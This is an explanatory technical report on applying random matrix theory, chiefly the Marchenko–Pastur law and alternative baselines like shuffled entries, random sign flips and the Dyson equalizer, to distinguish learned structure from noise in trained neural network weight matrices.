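# Using random matrix theory to tell learned structure from noise in neural network weights

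## Weight matrices, singular values and the random baseline

A neural network stores most of what it has learned in weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. Before training, the software fills these tables with random numbers. Training then repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the network does its task well. The trained matrices contain both learned structure and randomness, with no labels to distinguish them.

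Random matrix theory, the branch of mathematics that studies matrices with random entries, predicts quite precisely what a large matrix of pure noise looks like. Researchers can compare a trained weight matrix with that prediction and treat departures from it as possible learned structure. They need only the weights, so they don't have to run the network or have its training data. They compare singular values rather than individual weights, because a single weight gives almost no clue as to whether it is random.

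### Singular values and singular vectors

The 2×2 matrix W with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3) maps the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) to (10, 0) and the perpendicular unit vector (−0.8, 0.6) to (0, 5). It stretches the first by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 5, and the resulting vectors are also perpendicular.

Every matrix has such a set of directions. The input directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) in the example, are its right singular vectors. The output directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are its left singular vectors. The stretching factors 10 and 5 are its singular values, and the full set of singular values is the matrix's spectrum. The singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum with one term per singular value:

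W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sₘuₘvₘᵀ

Each term takes the input's component along the right singular vector v, multiplies it by s, and outputs the result along the left singular vector u. In the example, the first term is the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), and the second is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (−4, 3). Setting the singular value 5 to zero leaves only the first term, so W then maps any input along (−0.8, 0.6) to zero. Experiments that remove parts of a spectrum do the same to matrices with thousands of terms instead of two.

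W has n rows and m columns, with m ≤ n, and q = m/n measures how close W is to being square. Transposing a matrix that is wider than it is tall makes it fit this convention. The singular values stay the same, and the left and right singular vectors trade places. Many papers plot the eigenvalues of WᵀW instead, which are the squares of the singular values up to a constant factor (100 and 25 in the example).

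### The matrices inside a transformer

Much of the recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. All processing happens in the layers, each of which reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back through another.

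Attention layers use four matrices to move information between tokens. The query and key matrices each project the residual stream into a smaller space, and the match between one token's query and another token's key determines how strongly the first token draws on the second. The value matrix extracts the information to be moved, and the attention-output matrix writes it back into the residual stream at the first token's position. Several "heads" do this in parallel, each in its own small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

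Feedforward layers sit between the attention layers and process each token separately. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) uses the name up-projection for the matrix that maps the stream to a usually wider vector, and down-projection for the matrix that maps that vector back. Many newer models add a gate-projection matrix beside the up-projection. The layer passes one of the two projected vectors through a nonlinear function, then multiplies the two entry by entry before the down-projection.

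Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Such a rotation changes every individual weight but not the singular values, which is a fair argument for studying the spectrum rather than the entries.

The shapes of these matrices matter, and they differ between models. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) lists them for eleven models. Meta's language model LLaMA-3-8B has a residual stream of 4096 dimensions and 32 query heads, so its query and attention-output matrices are 4096×4096. To save memory, it has only 8 heads for keys and values, each serving four query heads, so its key and value matrices are 4096×1024. The older LLaMA-2-7B has 32 heads of every kind, so all four of its attention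 matrices are square.

### The spectrum of pure noise

Suppose now that W contains no learning at all. Its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and the same finite standard deviation σ. They need not be Gaussian. Let n and m grow without limit while m/n settles at q. Measured in units of σ√n, the singular values then fill the range from 1−√q to 1+√q, with density

p(x) = √{[x² − (1−√q)²] · [(1+√q)² − x²]} / (πqx)

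and no density outside it. This is the Marchenko–Pastur law, after the result that Marcenko and Pastur (1967), in *Distribution of Eigenvalues for Some Sets of Random Matrices*, proved (later authors mostly spell the first name Marchenko). The range is the bulk, and its two ends are the edges. An observed singular value beyond either edge is an outlier.

When W multiplies a unit vector chosen independently of it, each of the n output entries has standard deviation σ, so the output has length close to σ√n, which is 1 in these units. The singular values are not all 1 because the singular vectors depend on W. The top right singular vector, for example, is the direction in m-dimensional space that W stretches the most. Chance variation in how much W stretches different directions is small when m is much smaller than n, which makes the bulk narrow, and large when m equals n, which makes it wide.

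For the 4096×4096 matrix, q is 1 and the bulk runs from 0 to 2 in units of σ√n. The density simplifies to √(4−x²)/π, a quarter circle. About 14% of the singular values (about 590 of the 4096) lie above 1.5, and about 31% lie below 0.5. If the entries have standard deviation σ = 0.02, the unit σ√n is 0.02 × 64 = 1.28, so the largest singular value is about 2.56.

For the 4096×1024 key matrix, q is 1/4, its square root is 0.5, and the bulk runs from 0.5 to 1.5. If LLaMA-3's query and key matrices have the same σ, a singular value of 1.8 is therefore within the bulk for the query matrix but a clear outlier for the key matrix. Singular values cannot be negative, so a square matrix, whose bulk starts at 0, cannot have outliers below it. The key matrix can have them between 0 and 0.5, and Staats and colleagues find such outliers in the key and value matrices of a Llama model.

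All of this spread comes from noise. In the square noise matrix, the top 14% of singular values account for 42% of the sum of squares. A few hundred dominant directions in a network's spectrum are therefore not enough to show that what the network learned is concentrated there. A large singular value is a sign of learning only if it is larger than noise of the same shape and strength would produce.

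The law holds in the limit of large matrices. For a finite matrix, the share of eigenvalues below any given level is random and changes slightly from one draw to the next. Marcenko and Pastur proved that this share converges in probability to a fixed number, meaning that the chance of missing that number by more than any given tolerance goes to zero as the matrix grows. The law can therefore be used on a trained network, which supplies only one copy of each matrix, because one large matrix is enough to show the whole curve.

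However, the law describes only the proportion of singular values in each range, and ten stray values among 4096 barely change those proportions. A separate theorem shows that the largest singular value of a noise matrix also converges to the upper edge as the matrix grows. This theorem needs somewhat stronger assumptions (a finite fourth moment, so that huge entries are rare enough). At finite size, the largest value fluctuates around the edge by an amount that shrinks like m^(−2/3). For a 4096×4096 matrix of Gaussian noise, the edge is at 2 and the fluctuation is a few thousandths.

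### From nuclei and stock prices to trained networks

The mathematics predates deep learning and originally served other purposes. Marcenko and Pastur traced their problem to work by Freeman Dyson and Ilya Lifshitz on the energy spectra of disordered materials. They also noted its similarity to the random matrices that the physicist Eugene Wigner had used to describe the energy levels of heavy nuclei statistically, because those levels could not feasibly be calculated one by one. Pastur (1972), in *On the spectrum of random matrices*, studied a family of matrices that includes Wigner's and again found that the spectrum approaches a nonrandom limit as the matrices grow.

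Analysts of financial markets later used the same results to filter noise from correlation matrices. For ten uncorrelated stocks and 252 days of returns, every eigenvalue of the true correlation matrix is 1, but sampling error alone can push the measured eigenvalues up to about 1.44. Only an eigenvalue clearly above that suggests that some of the stocks really move together.

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the comparison to the weight matrices of trained networks. In a small image classification network, the singular values of a 512×512 layer formed the quarter circle before training. After training, a bulk of about the same width remained, but several singular values lay beyond its edge, the largest at roughly one and a half times the edge value. Many of the spectra from larger networks tail off gradually, with no clean edge,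 so it is unclear what the right baseline is for them.

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022), Thamm, Staats and Rosenow then applied a wider set of tests to image networks, including tests of the singular vectors and of the spacing between singular values. They concluded that most of each spectrum was statistically indistinguishable from noise, and that the departures were mainly among the largest singular values.

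### Signal plus noise, and the logic of the test

Behind most of this work is a simple assumption, the signal-plus-noise model:

W = W_signal + W_noise

Martin and Mahoney use a version of this model. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) adopts a form in which W_noise has independent entries with mean zero and equal variance, and W_signal has only a few nonzero singular values. Each component of W_signal is called a spike. A spike produces an outlier in W only when its strength exceeds a certain detection threshold.

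The spectrum can reveal structure that no inspection of individual weights would find. For example, adding one spike of strength 3, in the usual units, to the 4096×4096 noise matrix and spreading it evenly over all the entries changes each weight by 3σ/64, about 5% of the noise's standard deviation. The spike adds only about 0.2% to the sum of squared singular values. Yet it pushes one singular value far beyond the edge at 2, because all sixteen million changes line up along a single pair of directions.

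The model is an idealization. What a network learns may have more than a few components, and the remainder may not have independent entries. The random baseline supplies the null hypothesis that the matrix is pure noise, which Thamm and colleagues call the "zero information hypothesis". We work out the spectrum this hypothesis predicts and compare it with the observed one. If the two differ, and the baseline was fair, the matrix contains structure. If they agree, the matrix may still contain structure that the test failed to detect.

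Thamm and colleagues give a clear counterexample themselves. Suppose a "teacher" network with random weights labels the data, and a "student" with the same architecture trains until it copies the teacher perfectly. The student's weights are entirely learned, but because they reproduce random numbers, their spectrum shows no learned structure.

They also report a less contrived case. They trained a network on small colour photographs in a "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. It reached 50.4% accuracy on new images, compared with 55.2% for ordinary training. The spectrum of its second hidden layer almost matched the Marchenko–Pastur curve, and the singular vectors also looked random. Yet when they restored that layer's initial weights, accuracy fell to 42.3%, so about eight points of accuracy depended on a change that the tests on the matrix had missed.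 They say the tests missed it because the change was tiny compared with the initial weights, and they recommend analysing the difference between final and initial weights where both are available.

The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* treats agreement with random matrix theory as evidence of randomness. This is defensible, because a network that had learned something strong and simple would probably have produced outliers. But agreement does not prove randomness, and the lazy network is the sort of case where the inference fails.

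### Four things that go by the name of noise

The word "noise" causes some of the trouble, because people use it for at least four things that need not coincide.

The simplest kind of noise is left over from initialization. Some of the random values set before training remain in the matrix afterward, perhaps at a smaller scale if the training procedure steadily shrinks the weights. Thamm and colleagues describe the trained layers of their image networks as a random bulk from initialization plus a contribution with few components. This kind of noise fits the Marchenko–Pastur assumptions best. The network may still depend on it, because the other layers trained alongside these particular values and might work less well with a fresh draw from the same distribution.

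Training also adds randomness. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, so two runs that start from the same weights but see the data in a different order end up with different weights. These differences need not look like independent random entries, because each update to a layer combines the layer's inputs with error signals, so its randomness favours the directions in which those inputs vary. Noisier training can even make the weights look less random. When Martin and Mahoney cut the batch size from 500 to 2, which makes each update noisier, the spectra moved steadily away from the random prediction, and accuracy on new data rose.

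A statistician might also use "noise" to mean accidents of the training set, such as a mislabelled photograph, that a network memorizes although they will never recur. Because the network learns this noise, it can leave structure in the weights that lies well outside the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) uses this to detect overfitting. (Grokking is the delayed jump in accuracy on new data that some networks show long after they have fitted their training data.) The method randomizes a layer, compares its spectrum with the bulk, and treats large outliers that remain as a symptom of overfitting.

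Engineers who want to compress a network can define noise as whatever they can delete without hurting performance. What counts as noise then depends on how they measure performance. Dewage and colleagues zeroed randomly chosen singular values from what they class as the bulk of the spectrum in the attention matrices of LLaMA-1-7B. Their line between bulk and outliers rests on a rough estimate of the noise level, but the effect still differed sharply between two tests. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the sensible continuation of a short passage, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.4%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects, it fell from 35.2% to 29.2%. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so the model lost more than half of its margin over chance.

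## Choosing what to compare a trained matrix with

A trained matrix can look random compared with one baseline and highly structured compared with another. Each baseline keeps some properties of the trained matrix and randomizes the rest, so a difference between the two matrices points to the randomized properties. Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding which differences should count as learning.

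### Noise as it was before training

The initialization rule provides the most direct baseline. Martin and Mahoney used Glorot initialization in networks they trained, as did Thamm and colleagues. It gives every entry a variance of 2/(n+m). For a square matrix, σ√n is 1, and the bulk runs from 0 to 2. For a 4096×1024 matrix, σ√n is about 1.26, and the bulk runs from about 0.63 to 1.90.

This baseline depends only on the shape of the matrix and has no adjustable parameters. It can show that training changed the spectrum, but it does not reliably identify which singular values are learned, because training can also change the strength of the noise. In *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) trained a tiny GPT-style language model and followed its 64×16 key matrices. In the first layer, the initialization formula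 puts the upper edge of the bulk at 0.87. After 5,000 steps, a Marchenko–Pastur curve still accounted for about 80% of the spectrum, but its σ had grown by half, which moved the edge to 1.31. By the initialization formula, more than half of the final singular values would count as outliers, although most of those belong to the widened bulk. Aarts and colleagues suggest that the randomness of training widened it.

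A saved copy of the weights at step 0 is better, where one exists. The research group EleutherAI released such copies for its Pythia language models. A saved copy also works for initializations whose entries are not independent, such as random orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all equal. It can also be compared with the trained matrix entry by entry. Two unrelated 4096×4096 matrices typically have a correlation of about 0.0002 across their 16.8 million entries, so a correlation of 0.01 with the initial weights would stand out.

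### Whether any of the initialization survives

People often describe the bulk of a trained matrix as leftover initialization. For large language models, the arithmetic makes this unlikely. AdamW, the optimizer behind many of them, multiplies every weight by (1 − learning rate × weight decay) at each step and then adds an update computed from the gradients. Over a whole run, the initial matrix shrinks by a factor of about

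exp(−sum over all steps of learning rate × weight decay)

Meta reported training LLaMA-1-7B on a trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, which makes 250,000 steps, with a weight decay of 0.1. The learning rate fell along a cosine curve from 3×10⁻⁴ to a tenth of that, averaging about 1.65×10⁻⁴. The sum of learning rate times weight decay over all steps is therefore 250,000 × 1.65×10⁻⁴ × 0.1, or about 4.1. The final matrices contain the initial ones at exp(−4.1), or about 1.6%, of their original strength. LLaMA-2-7B had the same learning rates and weight decay but twice as many steps, which leaves about 0.03%.

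That 1.6% could supply even half of the bulk's variance in LLaMA-1-7B only if the standard deviation of the noise had fallen to about 2% of its initial value. Otherwise, most of the bulk must come from the updates. These decay too, but later ones have less time to decay. An update made halfway through the run keeps about 37% of its size. The bulk can therefore consist of accumulated randomness from the batches, learned structure spread over many components, or both, and a good Marchenko–Pastur fit does not show how much of each it contains.

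In some small image networks, it is reasonable to treat the bulk as mostly initialization. Thamm and colleagues, for example, trained their fully connected networks without weight decay, so nothing steadily erased the initial weights.

The formula tracks only the direct copy of the initial matrix, but the initial matrix can also affect the final weights indirectly. Each update depends on the current weights, so training can reinforce the initial pattern while weight decay shrinks the direct copy. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, found a strong version of this effect in a small image network. They measured how strongly each neuron's weights pointed along the principal directions of one layer's final weights over the course of training. The overall strength along the leading directions grew greatly, but the pattern across neurons stayed close to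 its random starting point. Training had amplified the initialization in useful directions instead of replacing it. This is one small network trained by plain stochastic gradient descent, so it is weak evidence about a language model trained with AdamW, but it shows that a direct share of zero would not rule out an indirect contribution from the initialization.

### Subtracting the initial weights

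Subtracting the initial matrix from the trained one isolates what training changed. Thamm and colleagues computed this difference for their lazily trained network. The gaps between its neighbouring singular values still followed the prediction for a random matrix. But its spectrum did not have the Marchenko–Pastur shape, and the singular vectors belonging to its largest singular values were clearly not random.

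When training uses weight decay, subtracting the initial matrix from the trained one can add noise. If only 1.6% of the initial matrix remains in the trained one, subtracting all of it leaves a negative copy at 98.4% of its original scale, so the difference contains more noise than the trained matrix did. Subtracting only the share that remains avoids this. The method works best for short runs such as fine-tuning, where the base model's weights serve as the initial matrix and have little time to decay.

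The difference also needs its own baseline, because its noise comes from training and may not have the same variance in every entry.

### Fitted white noise and shuffled entries

Most studies have only the trained matrix, so they usually compare it with white noise, meaning a matrix of the same shape whose entries are independent and have equal variance. They fit the standard deviation σ of these entries to the trained spectrum, so the baseline matches the apparent strength of the noise. This comparison can show whether part of the spectrum looks like white noise and what lies outside that part. It cannot show whether the noise has the right strength, because σ was fitted to the same spectrum.

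A good fit is weaker evidence when more parameters can be adjusted to achieve it. In the strict law, σ and the shape of the matrix determine both edges. Thamm and colleagues set the lower edge at the smallest observed singular value and then adjusted the upper edge and σ separately, so their curve can follow a bulk that the strict law would not. A failed fit is more informative, as with the second fully connected layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, where Martin and Mahoney found no good fit even when they adjusted σ and q together.

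Shuffling the entries replaces the fitted curve with an actual random matrix. The procedure is short:

1. Put all nm entries of the trained matrix back into it in random order.
2. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix.
3. Repeat (Martin and Mahoney suggest at least 100 times) and compare the trained spectrum with the collection of shuffled ones.

Shuffling the entries of a trained matrix keeps every weight's value, so the sum of squared singular values stays the same. It destroys the arrangement of the weights, including any low-rank structure and any tendency of some rows or columns to have larger weights than others. If the trained and shuffled spectra differ, the difference comes from that arrangement. The shuffled matrix is also the same size as the trained one, so repeated shuffles show how much the largest singular value varies by chance at that size.

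The main fault of shuffling is that it counts the signal as noise. Suppose a 4096×4096 matrix has noise of standard deviation σ plus 50 learned components, each of strength 10 in units of σ√n. In these units, the noise contributes 4096 to the sum of squared singular values, and the learned components contribute 5000. Shuffling spreads all of this evenly across the matrix, so the shuffled matrix has an effective σ 1.49 times the true one, and the edge of its bulk is at 2.98 instead of 2. A real outlier at 2.5 would fall inside the shuffled bulk and be missed. Martin and Mahoney therefore treat the shuffled variance as an overestimate.

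A few enormous weights cause a different problem. Shuffling moves them but doesn't make them smaller, so the shuffled matrix can also have outliers in its spectrum. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* looks for these outliers.

### Permuted columns and random signs

Statisticians worked on this problem long before it came up in neural networks. They usually have a data table, with one row per sample and one column per measured feature, and want to know how many of its components reflect structure rather than noise. Their standard tool is parallel analysis, which compares the table with scrambled versions of it.

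*Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes the classical version, which permutes the entries within each column separately and computes the singular values of the result, by default for 19 scrambled tables. If the largest singular value of the original table exceeds the largest of every scrambled table, the first component counts as real. The procedure then moves on to the second largest, and so on until a component fails. Permuting within columns destroys the relations between columns but, unlike a full shuffle, keeps each column's set of values.

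Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that the method reliably selects large components in certain models, but also that it misses smaller ones. The variance from large components remains in the scrambled tables and raises the threshold that smaller components must exceed, as in the shuffling example.

Permutation has the opposite fault, selecting too many components, when the noise level varies within a column. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, built a table with one real component and noise that was weak in the upper left, strong in the lower left and moderate on the right. Permutation selected eleven components, ten of them pure noise. Mixing the weak and strong entries in each column had evened out the noise and lowered the upper edge of the noise spectrum, so those ten components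 exceeded it.

Their remedy is to leave every entry where it is and flip its sign with probability one half. This preserves the size of each entry, and therefore the pattern of large and small entries, but destroys the coordination between signs. A component spread evenly over a matrix depends entirely on that coordination. In a 4096×4096 matrix, for example, random sign flips turn a component of strength 3, which changes each weight by ±3σ/64, into noise whose largest singular value is about 0.09 in the same units.

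The method also has an exact guarantee. If the entries are independent and symmetric around zero, the original matrix and its sign-flipped copies all have the same distribution, so the original is no more likely than any copy to have the largest top singular value. The chance of wrongly reporting a component is therefore at most 1 in 20 with 19 copies and at most 1 in 100 with 99. Hong and colleagues prove this for matrices of any size.

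Randomly flipping the signs of a matrix's entries looks well suited to weight matrices, whose entries usually scatter around zero, and it requires computing only the top singular value of each sign-flipped copy. It fails for components concentrated in very few weights. If a learned component consists of one very large entry, flipping the sign doesn't change the entry's size, so the component sets the baseline it is compared with. Strong components can also hide weaker ones.

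### Rows and columns with unequal noise

Some columns of a trained weight matrix may be noisier than others for reasons unrelated to what the layer learned, because a layer's updates vary most where its inputs do. Uneven noise can create false outliers, and a single noisy row is enough. If one row of a 4096×4096 noise matrix has three times the usual standard deviation, it produces a singular value of about 3.2, far above the edge at 2.

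Uneven noise can make the Marchenko–Pastur edge unreliable, as Landa and Kluger (2023) show in *The Dyson Equalizer*. They simulated a 2000×1000 matrix (in this report's orientation) with ten strong components, ten weak ones and noise that was even except in five rows and five columns, where it was stronger. Thirty singular values exceeded the edge. The largest ten came from the strong components, the next ten from the noisy rows and columns, and the last ten from the weak components, so no cutoff could have separated the real components from the false ones. In their other simulation, the noise varied across the whole matrix, which stretched the bulk until it covered all ten weak components.

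The solution is to divide each row and each column by a suitable factor so that the average noise variance is 1 in every row and every column, although the variance may still differ between entries. *Biwhitening Reveals the Rank of a Count Matrix* (2021) proves, for the rescaled noise it considers, that the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law and that the largest singular value converges to the law's upper edge. But its method for finding the factors relies on the size of a measurement largely determining its variance, which is true of count data but not of neural network weights.

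The Dyson equalizer estimates the factors from the matrix itself. It sets η to the median singular value and computes, for each column j,

g_j = sum over k of η·v_kj² / (s_k² + η²)

where s_k is the k-th singular value and v_kj is the j-th component of its right singular vector. The noise variance of column j is then proportional to 1/g_j − η. A quiet column lies mostly along directions with small singular values, which makes g_j large and the estimate small. A huge learned singular value hardly affects the sum, because its square is in the denominator. The rows work the same way with the left singular vectors, plus a term for output directions that W cannot reach when n is larger than m. Dividing each entry by the square root of its row variance times its column variance gives the equalized matrix.

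In both simulations, the equalized matrix followed the Marchenko–Pastur law and all twenty real components stood out. Landa and Kluger then applied the method to gene-activity data. Trained weights carry an extra risk because the network may have learned to give some neurons larger weights than others, and equalizing erases those differences. The method is therefore suited to finding directions that many rows and columns share, but not to finding important individual neurons.

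### Noise with a learned covariance

Guth and colleagues go further and let the noise itself contain the learning. Treat each row of W as one neuron's incoming weights. In their "rainbow" model, the rows are independent random draws from a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix C, so that

W = G·C^(1/2)

where G is white noise. The network learns C, which determines the input directions that its neurons weight heavily. The weights of any particular neuron remain a matter of chance. Here learned structure multiplies the noise, whereas in the signal-plus-noise model it is added to it.

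To test the model, Guth and colleagues estimated C, divided it out of the trained matrix and compared what remained with white noise. They didn't estimate C from W alone, because dividing out that estimate would make every singular value equal, whatever W was. Instead, they trained 50 image networks from different starting points, rotated their layers into alignment and averaged across the networks. In the sixth of seven hidden layers, dividing out C reduced the share of eigenvalues outside the Marchenko–Pastur range from more than 25% to 8%. In the second and fourth layers, 2% and 4% remained outside.

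Guth and colleagues also tested whether the network needs anything besides the covariances. Starting from the first layer, they drew new weights with the learned covariance, aligned the new layer's outputs with the original's, and then moved to the next layer. The widest trained network classified 92% of small colour photographs correctly. The redrawn network reached 85%, or 89% once they retrained its final classifier. Most comparable methods without learned features stay below 83%, but they cite one that reaches 90%, so the redrawn network's accuracy alone does not prove that the covariances capture everything important.

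These networks had fixed spatial filters and learned only how to combine channels, which helps the Gaussian assumption hold. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs, the Gaussian model was inadequate at practical widths. Guth and colleagues note that some neurons in networks trained on ImageNet specialize in recognizable things, and a random draw from a single Gaussian would not reproduce them.

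A language model is usually trained only once, so there are no other runs to average. The covariance of a layer's inputs may be a partial substitute. In one of the image networks, it approximated the main directions of C well, especially in early layers. But using this baseline means treating most of what a network learns as noise, so we should use it to look for structure in individual neurons, not for the directions that the layer as a whole has learned.

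### The dispute over heavy tails

All the baselines so far assume that the noise has an edge, but Martin and Mahoney argue that in large, well-trained networks there is often no edge. They describe a sequence of five stages. In the "random-like" stage, the Marchenko–Pastur law fits the whole spectrum. In "bleeding-out", a few values sit just past the edge, and in "bulk-plus-spikes", some are clearly separate from the bulk. In "bulk-decay", the bulk tapers off and the edge blurs. In the "heavy-tailed" stage, the spectrum declines so gradually that no Marchenko–Pastur curve fits. A sixth stage, "rank collapse", occurs when excessive regularization pushes many singular values to zero.

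In the heavy-tailed stage, the density of the squared singular values λ falls roughly as a power law, λ^(−α). The density of the singular values s then falls roughly as s^(−(2α−1)), so an α of 2 gives s^(−3) and an α of 4 gives s^(−7).

Their evidence includes 106 layers of image and language models available in 2018, in which more than 80% of the fitted exponents α lay between 2 and 4. For the image models, they also tried exponential, stretched exponential and lognormal curves, and in every layer a power law or a power law with a cutoff fitted best. In their batch-size experiment, the network's first fully connected layer passed through the stages in order, from random-like at a batch size of 250 to bleeding out at 100, bulk-plus-spikes at 32 and close to heavy-tailed at 2. Such an orderly progression is hard to explain as an accident of curve fitting.

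They use random matrices with power-law entries to model a matrix whose ordinary entries are strongly correlated, without claiming that the individual weights follow a power law. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, try to derive the pattern from statistical mechanics. They associate α = 2 with ideal learning and argue that it marks a boundary between generalization and overfitting. If this is right, α would measure a layer's quality without test data, which is a much stronger claim than that the spectrum has a long tail.

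Thamm and colleagues agree that the tails are long but reject the claim that they follow a power law. They used the Hill estimator, which measures the local slope of the tail on a plot with logarithmic axes. The slope should settle at a constant if the tail follows a power law, but in most of their networks it kept changing. In the last layer of VGG19, another image classifier, the slope corresponded to an exponent of about one for intermediate values and about two for the largest.

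They then tested whether a power law could plausibly have produced each spectrum by comparing the spectrum's misfit with those of 2,500 synthetic samples drawn from the fitted law. They rejected the power law in six of eight layers, including all four with 4096 singular values, where the p-values were about 0.001 or less. The two layers that passed were a convolutional layer with 300 singular values and AlexNet's last layer, with 1000. A false power law is harder to reject in a smaller sample, so passing is not strong evidence for a power law.

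Martin and Mahoney obtained the same exponents for AlexNet as Thamm and colleagues: 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. Martin and Mahoney had compared several curves to find the best fit, while Thamm and colleagues tested whether the best fit was good enough. A power law can fail that test even if it fits better than the other curves.

Martin and Mahoney could reasonably reply that a real layer might fail a strict test even if the theory is right, because in their simulations even random matrices built from power-law entries gave distorted spectra at realistic sizes. But if they attribute the misfit to finite matrix size, the fit is no longer much evidence for a power law over other long-tailed curves.

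Guth and colleagues offer a third explanation, attributing the departures from the Marchenko–Pastur law mainly to the learned covariance. When they plot the eigenvalues by rank, the leading ones decline exponentially, followed by a Marchenko–Pastur tail that is almost absent in the larger network, ResNet-18. An exponential decline with rank gives a density proportional to 1/λ, which is also a straight line on logarithmic axes, but with a shallower slope than Martin and Mahoney report. We therefore can't identify the mechanism from a straight line over a limited range. On present evidence, I would accept that the tails are long and that α is a useful description, but not that there is a universal power law.

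When choosing a baseline, whether the random spectrum has a sharp edge matters more than its exact shape. Suppose the entries of a random matrix are independent, with a density that falls as x^(−1−μ) for large x. For μ above 4, the usual edge survives in the limit, although some singular values of a finite matrix may fall beyond it. For μ between 2 and 4, the variance is finite, so most of the spectrum still approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law, but the largest singular values no longer stay near the edge. Martin and Mahoney treat the whole spectrum in this range as a power law, which can describe a finite matrix but not the limit. With μ = 2.5, the largest entry of a 4096×4096 matrix is typically around 350 standard deviations. That entry alone guarantees a singular value above 5, on a scale where the nominal edge is at 2, even though nothing in the matrix was learned. For μ below 2, the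 variance is infinite and even the bulk follows a power law.

A value beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge is not evidence of a learned direction if heavy-tailed noise is the right baseline. Martin and Mahoney, as well as Guth and colleagues, believe the tail is itself learned structure. If so, any cutoff within it separates stronger learning from weaker learning. In both cases, the number of "outliers" depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses.

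### Matching the baseline to the question

| Question | Baseline | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Did training change the spectrum? | Initialization formula | Stronger noise looks like learning |
| How much of the initial matrix remains? | Step-0 checkpoint, compared entry by entry | Few models come with one |
| What did training add? | Initial weights, subtracted at their surviving strength | The difference has uneven noise of its own |
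| Does part of the spectrum look like white noise? | Marchenko–Pastur law with fitted σ | A flexible fit can succeed too easily |
| Does the arrangement of the weights matter? | Shuffled entries | Strong signal raises the edge and hides weaker signal |
| Do columns share structure, given each column's values? | Entries permuted within columns | Uneven noise within columns creates false components |
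| Do the signs line up, given the size of every weight? | Random sign flips | Components concentrated in a few weights go unnoticed |
| Are there shared directions besides loud rows and columns? | Marchenko–Pastur law after the Dyson equalizer | Equalizing erases learned differences between neurons |
| Is there structure beyond the covariance of the neurons' weights? | Noise with a learned covariance | Most learning counts as noise |
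| Does the spectrum have a usable edge? | Power-law and other long-tailed curves | The best-fitting curve may still fit badly |

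## Fitting the bulk and placing the edge

Fitting a white-noise baseline means estimating σ. An overestimate makes real outliers look like part of the bulk, and an underestimate makes the largest noise values look like outliers.

In *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023) prune image classifiers during training by setting singular values below the edge to zero. They assume that the random part of a matrix adds nothing to accuracy, and they need no validation data to choose the cutoff. If the edge is too high, pruning deletes learned components.

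The usual steps are:

1. Compute the singular values.
2. Estimate σ in a way that outliers cannot inflate much.
3. Place the upper edge at σ√n·(1+√q).
4. Raise the edge by a small margin to allow for the matrix's finite size.
5. Count the singular values beyond the raised edge.
6. Compare the remaining singular values with the fitted curve. If the curve misses them, the count means little.

### Five ways to estimate σ

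The simplest estimate of σ is the standard deviation of all the entries. Like shuffling, this counts the signal as noise, so it comes out 49% too high in the earlier example with 50 learned components. One repair is to delete the singular values beyond the edge, recompute σ from the rest and repeat until the number of deleted values stops changing. This works in the example because the components produce singular values near 10, far beyond even the inflated edge at 2.98. But if many moderate components together raise the first edge above their own singular values, the first pass finds no outliers and the loop stops without correcting σ.

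The median singular value is much harder to inflate. For pure noise, it is 0.808σ√n in a square matrix and 0.957σ√n in a 4096×1024 matrix, so dividing the observed median by the right constant gives σ√n. For example, if a 4096×4096 matrix has a median singular value of 1.034, σ√n is 1.28 and the edge is at 2.56. In the 50-component example, the extra values at the top move the median by only 25 ranks, which raises the estimate of σ by about 1%.

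Ke, Ma and Lin (2020), in *Estimation of the number of spiked eigenvalues in a covariance matrix*, use many points of the spectrum instead of one. Their method, bulk eigenvalue matching analysis or BEMA, comes from statistics, where the aim is to count the real components in a data table. By default it ignores the top 20% and the bottom 20% of the spectrum. For each remaining rank k, it computes x_k, the singular value that noise with σ√n = 1 would have at that rank. It then plots the observed s_k² against x_k² and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope is the estimate of σ²n:

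σ̂²n = (sum of x_k²·s_k²) / (sum of x_k⁴)

Matching the median fits the same line through a single point, so a local irregularity in the spectrum affects it more. Nishikawa and colleagues use a variant of BEMA that fits the singular values rather than their squares. *Deep Learning Weight Pruning with RMT-SVD* (2023) uses BEMA to decide which singular values to remove from a network during training.

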